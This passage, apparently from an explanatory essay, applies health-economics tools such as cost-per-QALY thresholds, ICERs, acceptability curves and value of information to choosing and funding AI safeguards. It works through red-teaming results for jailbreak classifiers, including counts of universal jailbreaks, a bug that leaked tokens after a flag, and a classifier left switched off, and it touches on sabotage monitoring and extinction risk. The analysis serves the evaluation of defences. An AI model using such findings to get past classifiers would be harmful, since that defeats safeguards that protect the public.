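Once the company has priced the costs, it still needs a threshold, λ. The best-known thresholds in health care are NICE's. Since April 2026, NICE has used £25,000–£35,000 per QALY for new medicines in England, up from £20,000–£30,000. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* notes that NICE's committees have discretion within and beyond the range. The range for ultra-rare disease treatments is £100,000–£300,000 per QALY.

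These figures could mean either how much people would pay for a year of good health or how much health the same money would produce if the health service spent it on something else. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* argues that the first suits decisions about the size of the whole health budget, while a service whose budget is already fixed should use the second. Otherwise the service may buy a drug that patients value highly by cancelling treatments that would have done more good.

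Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the Estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence…*, estimated the second figure for England. They compared spending on 23 categories of care across local health authorities with death rates from the corresponding diseases, then converted the differences into QALYs. Their central estimate was that the health service loses one QALY for every £12,936 it has to take from other care, in 2008 money. They estimated an 89% chance that the true figure was below £20,000. If £12,936 still held, other patients would lose 2.7 QALYs for each one gained from a drug bought at £35,000 per QALY. Later studies produced estimates between £5,000 and £15,000, but *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* points out that these studies came from the same core group of researchers, and argues that the uncertainty deserves more attention.

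The 2026 increase did not follow from such evidence. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, attribute it to pressure from the US government during trade talks and warnings from drug companies that they would invest elsewhere. The British government argued that the change would support investment and give patients faster access to new medicines, and NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that nobody assessed how much health other patients would lose. The UK's health department uses £15,000 per QALY when it assesses its own policies, according to *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*. A country can therefore use more than one threshold at once, and the published one may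 be the result of negotiation.

An AI company with a fixed safety budget can apply Claxton and colleagues' reasoning without using QALYs. The hypothetical fraud filter costs £500 per fraud prevented. If the company's investigators prevent a fraud for every £400 they spend, moving £200,000 from them to the filter would prevent 400 frauds but allow 500 others. The right λ for this company is therefore £400. If it would pay £2,000 to prevent a fraud, it should enlarge the safety budget, but λ stays at £400 while the budget is fixed. The company should write down λ, the comparator and the period before it sees any results.

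### A threshold from safeguards already in use

The company in that example could calculate λ because the filter and the investigators prevent the same harm. Comparing a fraud filter with a monitor for sabotage would require something like a QALY for AI safety, which doesn't exist. IQWiG faced a similar problem, because Germany had no fixed national health budget and the institute had no common threshold. In a 2008 draft, it limited its aim to finding a ceiling price for a superior treatment within one therapeutic area.

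*The efficiency frontier approach to economic evaluation of health-care interventions* (2010) describes the method that an expert panel recommended. The analyst draws the efficiency frontier of the existing treatments for one disease, with cost on the horizontal axis and benefit, in any unit that suits the disease, on the vertical. A new treatment is reasonably efficient if it falls on the line or to its left, and needs further justification at that price if it falls to the right. If the new treatment is more effective than any existing one, the analyst can extend the last segment of the line, which makes λ the ICER of the last step that the health system already pays for.

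The frontier rule fits current AI evidence better than a general threshold does, because researchers can usually compare safeguards only when they are tested against the same attacks. Suppose the developer of s1.1-32B, the reasoning model from the previous section, already uses SafeChain, which lost 0.24 accuracy points for each point of harm avoided. DirectRefusal avoids 30 more points of harm. Under the rule, it could lose up to 7.2 more accuracy points without special justification, but it loses 23.8 more. The developer can reject DirectRefusal or explain why the extra safety justifies losing accuracy at more than three times the rate it accepted before.

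The rule treats the last safeguard as good value, which is a bigger weakness for AI than for medicine. A developer that overpaid once will keep overpaying, and one that has bought only cheap safeguards will reject any that cost more. Cotton-Barratt's account of the alignment tax suggests that the necessary safety work may cost more as systems become more capable. If so, a developer that never pays more per unit than it has before could stop well short of what is needed.

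Separate frontiers can also lead to inconsistent decisions. *The IQWiG methodology paper version 1.0*, a critique hosted by vfa, a German drug industry association, objected that different thresholds for different diseases are inefficient and could give some patients earlier access to care than others. A developer might likewise spend £1,000 to prevent a fraud but refuse to spend £100 to prevent an equally damaging data theft. The frontier is still a reasonable way to choose between safeguards against one kind of harm, but not to divide a budget between several kinds.

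German practice has since moved towards ordinary ICERs. IQWiG now compares a drug mainly with the standard treatment, using the extra cost per QALY or per unit of another outcome. Recommending a price based on all the treatments in an area "is not the focus". IQWiG does not turn the ICER alone into a decision, and it also gives decision-makers the drug's effect on total spending.

### What avoiding a catastrophe is worth

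For the largest risks, society may want to decide how big the safety budget should be. That calls for the other kind of threshold, based on what people would pay. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes this approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from US agencies' value of about $10 million for preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to someone, more than a year's US GDP per person. He also notes that Americans in effect gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

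Valuing each life at $10 million and counting only the 340 million people alive in the United States today gives a λ of $34 trillion per percentage point of extinction risk. At that λ, a safeguard that costs $1 billion would be worth buying if it lowered the risk by more than about 3 in 10 million. But no experiment could detect an effect that small, so a company could claim it for almost any project. A λ for extinction does not help much in choosing a jailbreak filter until someone can estimate the filter's effect on extinction risk.

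Jones asks a broader question, which is how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the danger. In the model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of some years, and the chance of this falls with spending s, the share of GDP spent each year:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αs)].

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones's main case sets δ₀ at 1%, φ at one half, and the period at ten years. It assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and it gives no weight to future generations. The best choice in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

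This result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, ten years of such spending comes to about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to count only one year of lost consumption but the safety benefit from ten years of spending. The last column below shows the calculation with all the years counted.

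| Assumptions | Jones's result, per year | All years' costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | About 5% |

Large spending can still be worthwhile with the correction, but only if the risk is higher or future people count for something. With a starting risk of 5% and the other assumptions as in the main case, the best spending is about 8% of GDP a year. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Under the corrected model, the best safety budget is large for someone who accepts the survey's estimates, and zero for someone who thinks the risk is 1% and counts only people now alive.

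Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, and a third of the runs gave zero because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. These results come from the same model, so the correction would lower them too.

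The model's weakest input is how much extinction risk a dollar of safety work removes. Nobody has measured this, and the first billion dollars may do far more than the hundredth. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, but this is a guess, chosen to be in the middle of a wide range. The model is useful for showing which beliefs justify a large budget, but its percentages should not be used as a spending target.

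### Fixed limits on catastrophic risk

Many people object to pricing a catastrophe at all, and think a developer should keep the chance of disaster below a fixed limit whatever that costs, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. They have good reasons. Nobody can compensate the victims if everyone dies, and most of the people at risk never agreed to it. A rule based on prices also permits more danger when the product becomes more valuable, so a company that expected to earn trillions could justify a risk that nobody else would accept. And since the company usually makes both estimates, it has an incentive to exaggerate the earnings and understate the risk.

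But a limit still implies a price. Suppose a regulator caps the yearly chance of catastrophe at 10 in 100,000, and a company has three options.

| Option | Yearly cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost per 1-in-100,000 reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguards | £10 million | 11 in 100,000 | – |
| Better safeguards | £30 million | 9 in 100,000 | £10 million |
| Best safeguards | £50 million | 2 in 100,000 | £2.9 million |

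The limit requires the company to move from the first option to the second, at a cost of £10 million for each 1-in-100,000 reduction in risk. It then allows the company to stop, although spending another £20 million would reduce risk further at less than a third of that cost per unit. A regulator that thought the first step was worth its cost should want the next step too. Calculating the implied price would have shown the regulator that the limit was in the wrong place.

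A well-known version of this conflict in health care is the "rule of rescue", the feeling that we must save an identifiable person in danger without asking the price. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* examines whether the rule explains NICE's higher threshold for very rare diseases. NICE sets a maximum even for these diseases, and each QALY gained at £100,000–£300,000 probably displaces between 6 and 60 QALYs elsewhere in the health service. The patients who lose those QALYs are as real as the ones with rare diseases but harder to identify, and refusing to discuss the price would not have helped them.

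An analyst can combine a limit with a price by first removing every option that breaks the limit, then choosing the remaining option with the highest net benefit. *EcoAlign* does something similar on a small scale when it discards unsafe lines of reasoning before comparing costs. In the example above, the limit rules out the basic safeguards, and the analyst chooses the best ones at any λ above £2.9 million per 1-in-100,000 reduction. Someone who rejects λ still needs cost data to find the cheapest option that meets the limit.

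If no safeguard is good enough, the only option left may be not to build or release the model, and the cost of the limit is then the model's entire value. OpenAI's commitment to pause at a critical level of cyber-risk was a limit of this kind. Such a commitment is most useful when a company makes it before knowing how much money a pause would lose, because afterwards the company will be tempted to move the limit. Both approaches depend on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the true chance could be ten times higher than the estimate, a system that appears to meet the limit comfortably may be well over it.

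## Working out how sure the result is

The net benefits in the previous section came from single figures, as if each test had measured its quantity exactly. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good case for testing how much this assumption matters, because the company has published the compute, the refusals and the number of successful attacks for several versions. The classifiers are filters against jailbreaks that would get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

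### Two generations of classifiers

The classifiers are trained on many example conversations, which a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed. In the first version, one classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reports expert testing of one system and the added compute and refusals of another. Experts attacked the first system for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later system added 23.7% to inference compute and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks, and it cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. An analyst who combined the expert testing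 of the first system with the compute and refusal figures of the second would be evaluating a system that doesn't exist. The refusal increase is also uncertain, because it amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that it was not statistically significant.

The second generation comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares four designs. The first has separate classifiers for requests and answers, much like the 2025 version. The second has one "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with its request. The third has two stages: a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The fourth replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal state, and passes on about 5.5%.

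Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by red-teaming, in which skilled people try to break a system to expose its weaknesses. They counted a serious vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Expert queries | Real traffic refused |
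|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last two compute figures fit the earlier formula for monitoring in stages. The small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one, so the two-stage system uses 43% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. That puts the large classifier alone at 64 on this scale. The probe uses almost no compute, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5.

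The reported drop in refusals depends heavily on the comparator. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the probe system's 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38 points and reports a drop of 87%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

### The break-even price of a refusal

If these figures are exact, the two-stage system dominates the exchange classifier, and the probe system dominates the separate classifiers. Of the two remaining systems, the probe system uses less compute and has a lower rate of vulnerabilities, but it refuses 14 more queries per 100,000.

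A break-even analysis finds the value of an unknown input, here the cost of a refusal, at which two options are equally good. If the separate classifiers add 23.7% to inference compute, as the 2025 version did, the two-stage system adds 6.6% and the probe system 0.8%. The probe system therefore saves about 5.8% of inference compute, which over 100,000 queries is the compute of 5,760 queries, or 411 for each extra refusal. Even if robustness is given no value, the probe system is better unless a refusal costs more than about 410 queries' worth of compute. At 1p a query, that is £4.10, far more than the 2p or 20p in the previous section's example. A biologist who loses an afternoon's work might still put the cost higher.

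The analyst can then change one input at a time and see how far the answer moves, which is a one-way sensitivity analysis.

| Change | Break-even cost of a refusal, in queries' compute |
|---|---|
| None | 411 |
| The separate classifiers add 29% instead of 23.7% | 503 |
| Half of the extra refusals stopped real misuse | 823 |
| The probe system refuses 28 more per 100,000 instead of 14 | 206 |

The 29% comes from Anthropic's statement that the probe system adds roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0. If that 1% is 3.5% of the base, the base is about 29%, although the difference from 23.7% may be only rounding. The third row allows for any real attacks among the refusals, since the refusal rates count every blocked query in real traffic. The fourth allows for differences in how the researchers measured refusals, since the probe system's rate comes from a month in which it ran alongside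 real traffic, while the other rates come from each system's first week in use.

None of these changes would alter the choice for a general chat service. But a one-way analysis doesn't show how likely each change is, or what happens when several inputs are wrong together. This one also left out robustness, the least certain measurement.

### How much one vulnerability can prove

The experts found only one serious vulnerability in the probe system. If they had found two, its rate would have been 0.0101 per thousand queries, higher than the two-stage system's 0.0088, and the ranking would have reversed.

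If each attempt has the same tiny chance of success and the attempts are independent, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution. An exact 95% interval then runs between two extremes. At the upper end, the true rate is so high that finding one vulnerability or none would happen only 2.5% of the time. If μ is the number the experts would find on average, this means

e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025,

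which gives μ = 5.57, or 0.028 per thousand queries. At the lower end, the rate is so low that finding even one would happen only 2.5% of the time, which gives 0.0001.

| System | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe system | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

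The upper end of the probe system's interval is more than 200 times the lower end, and the interval contains the other three estimates. This overlap doesn't show that the systems are equally robust. A decision-maker needs the probability that one system is better than another. Calculating it requires a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before the test. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice when little is known. For counts, it gives the rate a gamma distribution with shape n + ½ after n finds. With this prior, the probe system has a 92% chance of being more robust than the separate classifiers and a 67% chance of being more robust than the two-stage system.

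The prior matters when counts are this low. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible before seeing the data, the two probabilities fall to 88% and 58%. So there is fairly good evidence that the probe system is more robust than the separate classifiers, but very little that it is more robust than the two-stage system.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the probe system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first find among the four systems. This adds little evidence that the probe system is harder to break than the two-stage system, which had five vulnerabilities. The quickest of five finds will tend to be quicker than a single find even if the systems are equally hard to break. The two-stage system's vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours each.

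A test in which no attack succeeds has limits too. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far one result can move a reader's beliefs, and shows that below a certain rate of harm no benchmark of feasible size can give the required evidence of safety. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 independent trials. This result multiplies the odds that the model is perfectly safe, rather than failing once in 100 trials on average, by about 23,000. If the alternative is one failure in 10,000 trials, the odds increase by a factor of only 1.1. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

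### What the intervals leave out

The intervals measure only chance variation within one test, but the four tests also differed. The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage system protected Claude Opus 4, and the probe system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in models matters little, because the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is. Before testing the two-stage and probe systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions and marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so testers may have stopped reporting some that would have counted as serious. Because these two systems were tested under the same revised rules, comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either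 with the separate classifiers.

The number of queries is also uncertain. To leave out people using the free access for other things, Cunningham and colleagues counted only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. The denominator therefore depends partly on how often the classifiers refuse, which is a property of the system under test.

Attempts are not independent either, because testers learn from their failures and reuse what works. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the separate classifiers came from only four ideas, the interval for that system would widen from 0.010–0.032 to about 0.005–0.048.

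A public test of the first-generation classifiers shows how an early estimate of the success rate can be too low when attackers learn. In February 2025, 339 people attacked a protected model in more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. If the chats were spread evenly, a Poisson calculation at that point would have given a 95% upper bound of about one expected success in the last two days. According to Anthropic, four people succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company had announced cash prizes on the third day and left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In ordinary use it could have repaired them, but real attackers may also have longer than a week.

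Attackers outside the test can also be more capable than those in it. No single jailbreak in the two-stage system's reward programme got the system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A count also gives every vulnerability the same weight. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak that led to export controls on that model gave attackers little new, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, one jailbreak at level 4 is as serious as 125 at level 1.

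Finally, a classifier provides no protection while it is switched off. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported an 11-month gap that red-teaming the classifier could not have revealed. Sharma and colleagues encountered a smaller fault of this kind in 2025, when an error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. An analyst should add a separate estimate of how often the safeguard fails to run.

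### Why the ratio breaks down near zero

An ICER becomes unstable when the extra effect may be close to zero. The next table leaves out the compute saving and shows the probe system's extra refusals divided by its reduction in vulnerabilities, both relative to the two-stage system. Refusals are counted per 100,000 ordinary queries and vulnerabilities per 100,000 expert queries.

| Vulnerabilities found in the probe system | Change in vulnerability rate | Extra refusals per vulnerability avoided |
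|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 lower | 16 |
| 1 (actual result) | 0.37 lower | 37 |
| 2 | 0.13 higher | −107 |

One more find changes the ratio from 37 to −107 because the difference in robustness changes sign. As that difference shrinks to zero, the ratio grows without limit, and just past zero it becomes a very large negative number. An average of simulated ratios would mix very large positive and negative numbers and be meaningless, and a confidence interval would have the same problem.

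The problem is familiar in medicine. *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support* evaluates mechanical support for patients whose hearts are failing after a heart attack. It treats intervals for the ICER as unstable because the gain in QALYs is small, so it instead reports about a 20% chance that the treatment is cost-effective at €50,000 per QALY and a 73% chance at €100,000. Such probabilities can be calculated from net benefit, which stays finite when the effect is zero because it is a difference, not a ratio.

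### Varying everything at once

In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, the analyst gives every uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the extra cost and extra effect, and plots them as a point on the cost-effectiveness plane. Repeating this thousands of times produces a cloud of points. Each distribution should fit the data; a gamma distribution, for example, can suit a rate of rare events. Inputs that rise and fall together need linked draws, or the cloud will have the wrong shape.

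An acceptability curve summarises the cloud of points, and *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* describes how to draw one. For a threshold λ, the analyst draws a line with slope λ through the origin and counts the share of points below and to the right of it. That share is the probability that the new option is cost-effective at λ, and the curve plots it for a range of thresholds. In *The cost-effectiveness of exercise referral schemes*, for example, the probability is 51% at £20,000 per QALY and 88% at £30,000.

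To draw a curve for the probe system, suppose a company handles a billion queries a year at 1p of compute each. Compared with the two-stage system,

yearly net benefit = £576,000 − 140,000p + λ(θ₂ − θₚ).

The first term is the saving in compute, and the second is the cost of 140,000 extra refusals at a price p. In the third term, θ₂ and θₚ are the two-stage and probe systems' vulnerabilities per 100,000 expert queries, and λ is what the company would pay each year to lower that rate by one. The vulnerability rate is a surrogate outcome, so choosing λ involves judging how much real harm goes with a given rate. If only the two rates are uncertain, and each has a Jeffreys prior, the probability that the probe system is the better choice is as follows.

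| λ | If a refusal costs £1 | If a refusal costs £10 |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 100% | 0% |
| £500,000 | 92% | 1% |
| £1 million | 84% | 18% |
| £5 million | 71% | 58% |
| £20 million | 68% | 65% |

At λ = 0, only compute and refusals matter. As λ rises, robustness matters more, and both columns approach 67%, the chance that the probe system is more robust. The second column never reaches 100%, however high the threshold. *A review of cost-effectiveness analysis* explains that this happens whenever some of the points show the new option to be less effective. A curve can also fall, as the first column does, when the new option saves money but may do less good.

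The curve gives the probability of being right but not the size of the loss from being wrong. If a refusal costs £10 and λ is £3.5 million, the probe system has a 53% chance of being better, but its expected net benefit is about £90,000 a year lower than the two-stage system's. If the probe system is less robust, it may be much less robust, because a single find in 198,000 attempts can't rule out a high rate. A company that wants the best average result should therefore choose the two-stage system, even though the probe system would probably turn out better.

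The best choice can also have a fairly low probability of being right. In *Using Genomic Information to Guide Ibrutinib Treatment Decisions in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukaemia*, the most cost-effective strategy at a £30,000 threshold had only a 65–66% chance of being the correct choice. With many options, this probability can be below 50% even for the best one.

Readers may also mistake these probabilities for significance tests. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* notes that a one-sided p-value matches the probability on the curve only in a Bayesian analysis with an uninformative prior. The probabilities also cover only the uncertainty that the analyst put into the model. The table treats the refusal counts as exact and ignores the differences between the red-teaming programmes, so it should make the result look more certain than the company believes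 it is.

### When more red-teaming is worth buying

When a result is this uncertain, the company can choose now or pay for more testing first. Value-of-information analysis compares these options, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* sets out the main measures. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning every uncertain input exactly. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the average gain from learning only some of them exactly. A one-way sensitivity analysis shows how much an input moves the result, but an input can move the result a great deal without ever changing the best choice, in which case its EVPPI is zero. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from one particular study. No study can be worth more than the EVPI, so the company can rule out any study that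 costs more than that before designing it.

For a choice between two options, the EVPI is the probability that today's choice is wrong multiplied by the average loss if it is. In the example, if a refusal costs £1 and λ is £1 million, the company should choose the probe system. That choice has a 16% chance of being wrong, with an average loss of about £580,000 a year if it is, so perfect information is worth about £95,000 a year.

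The company could repeat the red-teaming of the probe system with another 198,000 attempts. The original took an estimated 1,736 hours, so a repeat would cost about £174,000 at £100 an hour. The table compares the value of a repeat in two situations. In both, the probe system is the better choice on present evidence.

| | Refusal costs £1, λ = £1 million | Refusal costs £10, λ = £5 million |
|---|---|---|
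| Finds needed to change the choice | 5 or more | 2 or more |
| Chance of that many | 6% | 38% |
| Value of perfect information, per year | £95,000 | £1.3 million |
| Value of the repeat, per year | £34,000 | £750,000 |

In the first situation, the repeat isn't worth buying if the company will use the classifier for only a year, because even perfect information is worth less than the study costs. In the second, the repeat is worth more than four times its cost. Both situations have the same red-teaming data, but more testing is valuable in the second because compute, refusals and robustness nearly balance there, so a few more finds would change the decision.

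The value of repeating the study also depends on how long the company uses the classifier. Health economists multiply the EVPI per patient by the number of patients whom the decision will affect. In *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, a study of HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, that number is 1.6 million people over the treatment's assumed 50-year lifetime. Recent versions of Fable lasted ten to twelve weeks. Over twelve weeks, the repeat in the second situation would be worth about £174,000, almost exactly what it costs, if the results arrived on the first day. However, the first generation's red-teaming lasted two months. A slow study of a classifier that will soon be replaced may be worthless, however good its data are, unless the next version is similar enough for the results to apply to it.

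Red-teamers may find a weakness that the company can repair. These figures leave out that benefit, which exists even if the choice between systems stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming to measure a rate from red-teaming to find examples of unwanted behaviour nobody had thought of. An analyst who values only the measurement will spend too little on the second kind.

### Expected net benefit or precaution

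Many health economists think that expected net benefit alone should determine which option to adopt, and that uncertainty matters only for deciding whether to collect more evidence. The rule described in *Value of Information* is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss under current knowledge. Keeping the existing option also carries risks. If the company in the first situation refused to switch until it was 95% sure that the probe system was more robust, it would give up £436,000 a year, net of the cost of the extra refusals, to keep a system that is probably less robust. The 95% standard is useful for deciding what to believe, but it doesn't account for the cost of each mistake.

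The case for precaution is strongest under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on a model that would produce them. One example is the risk that Fable 5 would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

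Suppose such a block costs users £5 million and prevents a catastrophe that would cost £10 billion. Some experts put the chance of that catastrophe without the block at 1 in 200, and others at 1 in 200,000.

| True chance of catastrophe | Expected loss without the block | Cost of the block | Loss from choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | £50 million | £5 million | £45 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | £50,000 | £5 million | £4.95 million |

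Blocking has the higher expected net benefit if the pessimists have at least a 10% chance of being right. The decision therefore depends on whether that chance is, say, 5% or 15%, which the company can't determine by experiment. A precautionary rule doesn't require knowing the chance. Under the minimax regret rule, for instance, the company would choose the option whose worst mistake is smallest. Here that option is blocking, since blocking wrongly loses at most £4.95 million and not blocking could lose £45 million.

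Supporters of expected net benefit can reply that the rule only hides the probabilities, because its result depends on the most extreme estimate the analyst includes in the table. If someone adds an estimate of 1 in 2, the rule would justify spending billions on the block, however few experts believed it. Precaution can also be a reason against the block, because blocking biology questions could delay a treatment that would save many lives. If a catastrophe would be irreversible but a block would not, the analyst can include that difference in the expected values by counting the benefit of being able to lift the block later.

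These replies show that precaution needs limits, but they don't supply the missing probability. The company can reasonably use expected net benefit where the data can support it and the choice is reversible, as when comparing two classifiers on compute and ordinary refusals. Where the harm would be irreversible and the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, the company has better reason to start with the stricter option, provided it also sets a review date. Without one, a temporary block may become permanent because nobody can prove that lifting it is safe.

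In August 2026, two months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic narrowed the biology block and cut the number of biology questions that went to a weaker model by about 85%. It did this by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it to distinguish ordinary health questions from risky research more accurately, not because it had found the danger to be smaller than it feared. It kept the block on subjects such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 was more skilled at cyberattacks, and Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity requests, but the improved safeguards still blocked fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's had at launch. In both cases, better classifiers reduced the disruption to harmless use, while the probability of a catastrophe remained unknown.
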